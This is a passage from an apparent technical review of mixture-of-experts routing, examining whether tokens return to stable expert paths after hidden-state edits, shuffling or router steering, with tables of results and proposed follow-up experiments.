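|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% |
| 100 | 48.18% |
| 500 | 48.86% |
| All | 48.71% |

A model can therefore do about as well with 500 paths as with free routing. But the restricted models' experts could adapt to the permitted paths during nearly all of training, and the restriction itself kept tokens on those paths. The result therefore doesn't show whether tokens in a model trained with free routing would return to one of 500 paths after an edit.

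In another experiment, Gu and colleagues shuffled the expert numbers in each layer with a given probability, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. With every layer shuffled, perplexity rose by 237%, to about 41, in the model with shared routers and by 5,328%, to about 700, in the one with independent routers. (The paper prints the second percentage as "5.328%", but only 5,328% fits its statement that the shared version is 22.5 times as robust.) The shared version tolerates wrong experts much better, though its predictions also become far worse. The experiment doesn't show whether tokens can return to their usual path after a disturbance, because the shuffling continued in every layer. Shuffling one layer and leaving the later ones alone would test that.

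Wang and colleagues restored the original routes from outside the model after a similar disturbance. They scrambled the experts' scores in one, four or all 16 layers of merged OLMoE models, then replayed the expert choices from undisturbed runs. Replay raised accuracy by 12.5–14.8 percentage points when they had scrambled four layers and by 26.6–32.8 points when they had scrambled all 16. It had no statistically clear effect when they had scrambled only one. This could be because later routers recover, because the wrong experts in one layer matter little, or because the test was too small to detect an effect.

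### Why common paths need not attract tokens

Ye and colleagues give the best evidence that paths are meaningful. They recorded the top-ranked expert in layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained brand names such as Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo, and a third contained words for nutritional substances in all three languages. Chance can't explain these groups, because 32 experts per layer allow about 35 trillion paths through the nine layers.

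They also tested where this structure comes from. In each layer, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters three separate times, using the router-visible part of the hidden state, the router-blind part, and the full state. For each version, they grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers and took ten tokens from each group. Those ten tokens included an average of 4.3 different words or word pieces for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part, and 1.4 for the full state. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in every case, but the blind part's groups were mostly repeats of the same word, while the visible part's groups contained different words with a shared function.

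A token's path therefore carries information about its role in the text. An edit that changes a token's apparent role, such as from the colon of a type annotation in code to the colon of a clock time, would plausibly move the token onto a path that other tokens already use. An experimenter could check this by comparing the edited token's path with the paths of unedited tokens. A close match over many layers would be evidence of a coherent alternative path rather than a series of unrelated expert swaps.

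Even a close match wouldn't show that the path attracts disturbed tokens. Tokens with the same function may share a path because their hidden states were already similar when they entered layer 8 and stayed similar afterwards. In the first row of the one-number table, layers pass every difference on unchanged. Tokens that start close together would stay close and form clear groups, but a token pushed out of its group by an edit would never return. Showing attraction would require evidence that differences shrink. An experimenter could push tokens slightly off a common path and measure whether their later expert sets become more like those of the undisturbed group.

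### Predicting a token's later experts

Routing in later layers can often be predicted from earlier ones, which could also suggest that tokens settle on a path. Labzin and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the router-visible state. With the layers' coordinates matched, the rule explained 39–71% of the variation in that state at the next layer across four models. Assuming that the state stayed the same explained 14–61%, so the rule describes a change from layer to layer and not just slow drift.

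This fitted rule is weak evidence of what happens to an edit. Suppose the router-visible state is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance, and the next router reads only the first part plus some new material. The best linear prediction of the next state will then be smaller than the current state, as if differences shrank from layer to layer. But an edit to the first part would carry over at full strength, while an edit to the second would disappear by the next router.

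Labzin and colleagues also replaced the routers' real inputs with predicted ones for several layers in a row. In the 32-layer Phi-tiny-MoE, doing this for eight layers raised the prediction loss by 0.25, and doing it for ten raised it by 0.30. The errors accumulated, but the routers couldn't respond to the real hidden states, so this doesn't show that routing fails to recover from an edit.

The separate routing state in the models of Javat and Kazakov is a built-in memory of earlier layers. It is a list of 128 numbers that starts at zero for every token, and each layer adds an update computed from the output of its shared expert:

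```
s_next = clip(s + u, −5, 5)        each number in u lies between −1 and 1
```

Measured in absolute value, updates from layers before the most recent one made up more than 90% of the routing state's direct contribution to the choice between the second- and third-ranked experts.

Javat and Kazakov trained probes to predict a token's top expert one, four or eight layers ahead from its routing state. They compared this routing state with 128 directions from the same model's hidden state, and with the routing state of separate models in which each update replaced the last one instead of adding to it.

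| Information used for the prediction | SmolLM2-based model | Gemma-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated routing state | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Latest update only | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| 128 directions of the ordinary hidden state | 83.4% | 84.1% |

Accumulating updates makes later routing much easier to predict from the routing state. But the ordinary hidden state holds at least as much information, so predictable routing doesn't require a special memory.

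Under the update rule, a memory can also preserve a change without attracting tokens to a path. If an edit changes one number in the list by 0.6 and later updates stay the same, the difference remains 0.6 in every later layer. Only clipping at −5 and 5 can remove it, which returns the edited state to the original one instead of holding it on a new path. For example, if the original value is 4.8, the edited value is 4.2 and the next update adds 0.9, both values become 5. This may happen fairly often, since about a third of the numbers were at a limit halfway through one SmolLM2-based model.

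Removing one update, as in the earlier test, changed later expert choices less in models that replace updates than in models that accumulate them. The average Jaccard distance was 0.030 in the SmolLM2-based models and 0.049 in the Gemma-based ones, about three-eighths and a quarter, respectively, of the values in the accumulating models. Across three training runs, the difference was clear for Gemma but uncertain for SmolLM2. This fits the idea that a memory makes rerouting last longer, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the removed update could come from any earlier layer in the accumulating models, while in the others it always came from the layer just before the router under study.

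### Steering tokens onto a chosen path

Athmaram and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when an intervention puts a token on a different path. They found the most common top expert for tokens with a given role in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then biased the routers towards those experts while the model generated text, without editing the hidden state.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model prompts ending in a colon that introduces a type annotation in code, and steered it towards the expert path that colons take in clock times. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters in the output, while steering towards random experts produced 2%. The model wrote strings of digits instead of types such as a list of integers.

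They then steered only some of the 12 generated tokens:

| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

Steering the first four tokens clearly affected the text that came after them. If all 12 tokens were the same length and the four steered ones contained only digits, those four would make up 33% of the text. The other eight would then have to be about 40% digits, nearly five times the unsteered level of 8.5%, to bring the total to 60%. When only the first token was steered, the same calculation puts the other 11 at about 14% digits, not far above the unsteered level, so most of the rise could have come from the steered token itself.

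Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a digit in the text makes further digits more likely, so the format reinforces itself. The late-steering result also fits this explanation. Steering began after the first four tokens, and if those had the usual share of digits, about 57% of the eight steered tokens were digits, compared with 79% when steering began at the start. The ordinary code at the beginning may have made digits less likely.

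Steering towards a topic's path had much less effect on the text. The researchers built a path for religion from Chinese words and used it to steer neutral English prompts. This made English religion words 7.1 times as probable as steering towards random experts did. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as probable, but their share of the generated text stayed at about 1%, no higher than with random experts.

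Athmaram and colleagues propose that topic words don't reinforce themselves as digits do. A simpler explanation is that the steering was too weak to start the reinforcement. Even with steering, religion words had a total probability of only 0.8% at each step. If the model sampled from its probabilities, about one in six 20-token texts would contain a religion word. Clock-time tokens reached a probability of 46% in one test. Inserting a few religion words into the text and measuring how many more follow would distinguish between the two explanations.

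How well these results apply to a hidden-state edit depends on the strength of the bias. The top expert normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, and the bias raised that weight to about 0.96. When the researchers gave the religion experts a nominal weight of 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as probable as without steering, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. An edit that causes the same experts to be selected, but with the lowest gate weights in the set, might therefore change the path without changing the model's predictions much.

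The format result was also weaker in OLMoE. When the total weight of the selected experts was kept at its normal level, the share of digits rose only from 4% to 28%, and just 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

### Persistence across layers and across words

When the model generates a new token, that token's residual stream starts from its own embedding in the first layer. A standard router makes each choice from the current token's hidden state alone, with no memory of its earlier choices (*Sticky Routing*, 2026). An intervention on one token can therefore reach the next only through the text already written and the keys and values stored by the attention layers. Since the intervention can still affect later tokens in these ways, the run of digits after the steering stops isn't evidence that the routers are locked onto a path.

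If the model has just written four digits, the routers will probably send the next token to experts that suit a string of digits. They would do the same if a person had typed those digits, so in that case the routing follows the text. Athmaram and colleagues measured word probabilities and the generated text, but not which experts the later, unbiased layers selected, so their results don't show whether the tokens stayed on the chosen path.

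The comparison of layer bands gives indirect evidence about whether tokens stay on an expert path within one pass. For religion, steering either of the two middle eight-layer bands made religion words 3.5 or 8.4 times as probable as steering towards random experts did. Steering any other eight-layer band had no effect. Steering towards the clock-time path gave a similar pattern, with a probability of 0.42 for middle layers and 0.08 for early ones. If early steering kept a token on a path through the rest of the network, it should have worked about as well as middle steering, because the token would have reached the relevant middle experts without further steering. Evidently, early steering did not keep tokens on the path strongly enough to affect the output. But the early experts may not distinguish these topics and formats, in which case early steering wouldn't have put the token on the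 relevant path in the first place.

Unedited tokens show how much routing normally carries over from one token to the next. *Sticky Routing* reports that consecutive tokens routinely use entirely different experts. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) traced Qwen3-30B-A3B on prose, code, mathematics and medical text, and found that adjacent tokens reuse experts twice as often as chance. If chance means equal use of all experts, adjacent tokens share only about one of their eight experts.

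Popular experts can account for part of this overlap. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) separates the overlap expected if tokens chose experts independently, given each expert's popularity, from the additional overlap between neighbours. In six of eight models, the additional part made up 69–92% of the total, so neighbouring tokens have related routes even without an intervention. Experts shared by a rerouted token and its successor are therefore evidence that the edit's path has persisted only if the overlap exceeds this ordinary level.

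Replaying the text would show whether the effect of steering persists only through the generated words or also through the stored keys and values. The experimenter steers the first four tokens, stops steering, and records which experts the model selects for the words that follow. The same text is then run from the beginning through the unedited model, so that no stored keys or values come from a steered run. If the expert sets match, the words alone explain the later routing. If they differ, the stored keys and values have carried some effect of the steering forward, as they can in Zhu's experiments after even a tiny change to one hidden state. Neither result would show that a path is stable within a single pass. Testing that requires disturbing one token partway through the layers and checking whether it returns to its path.
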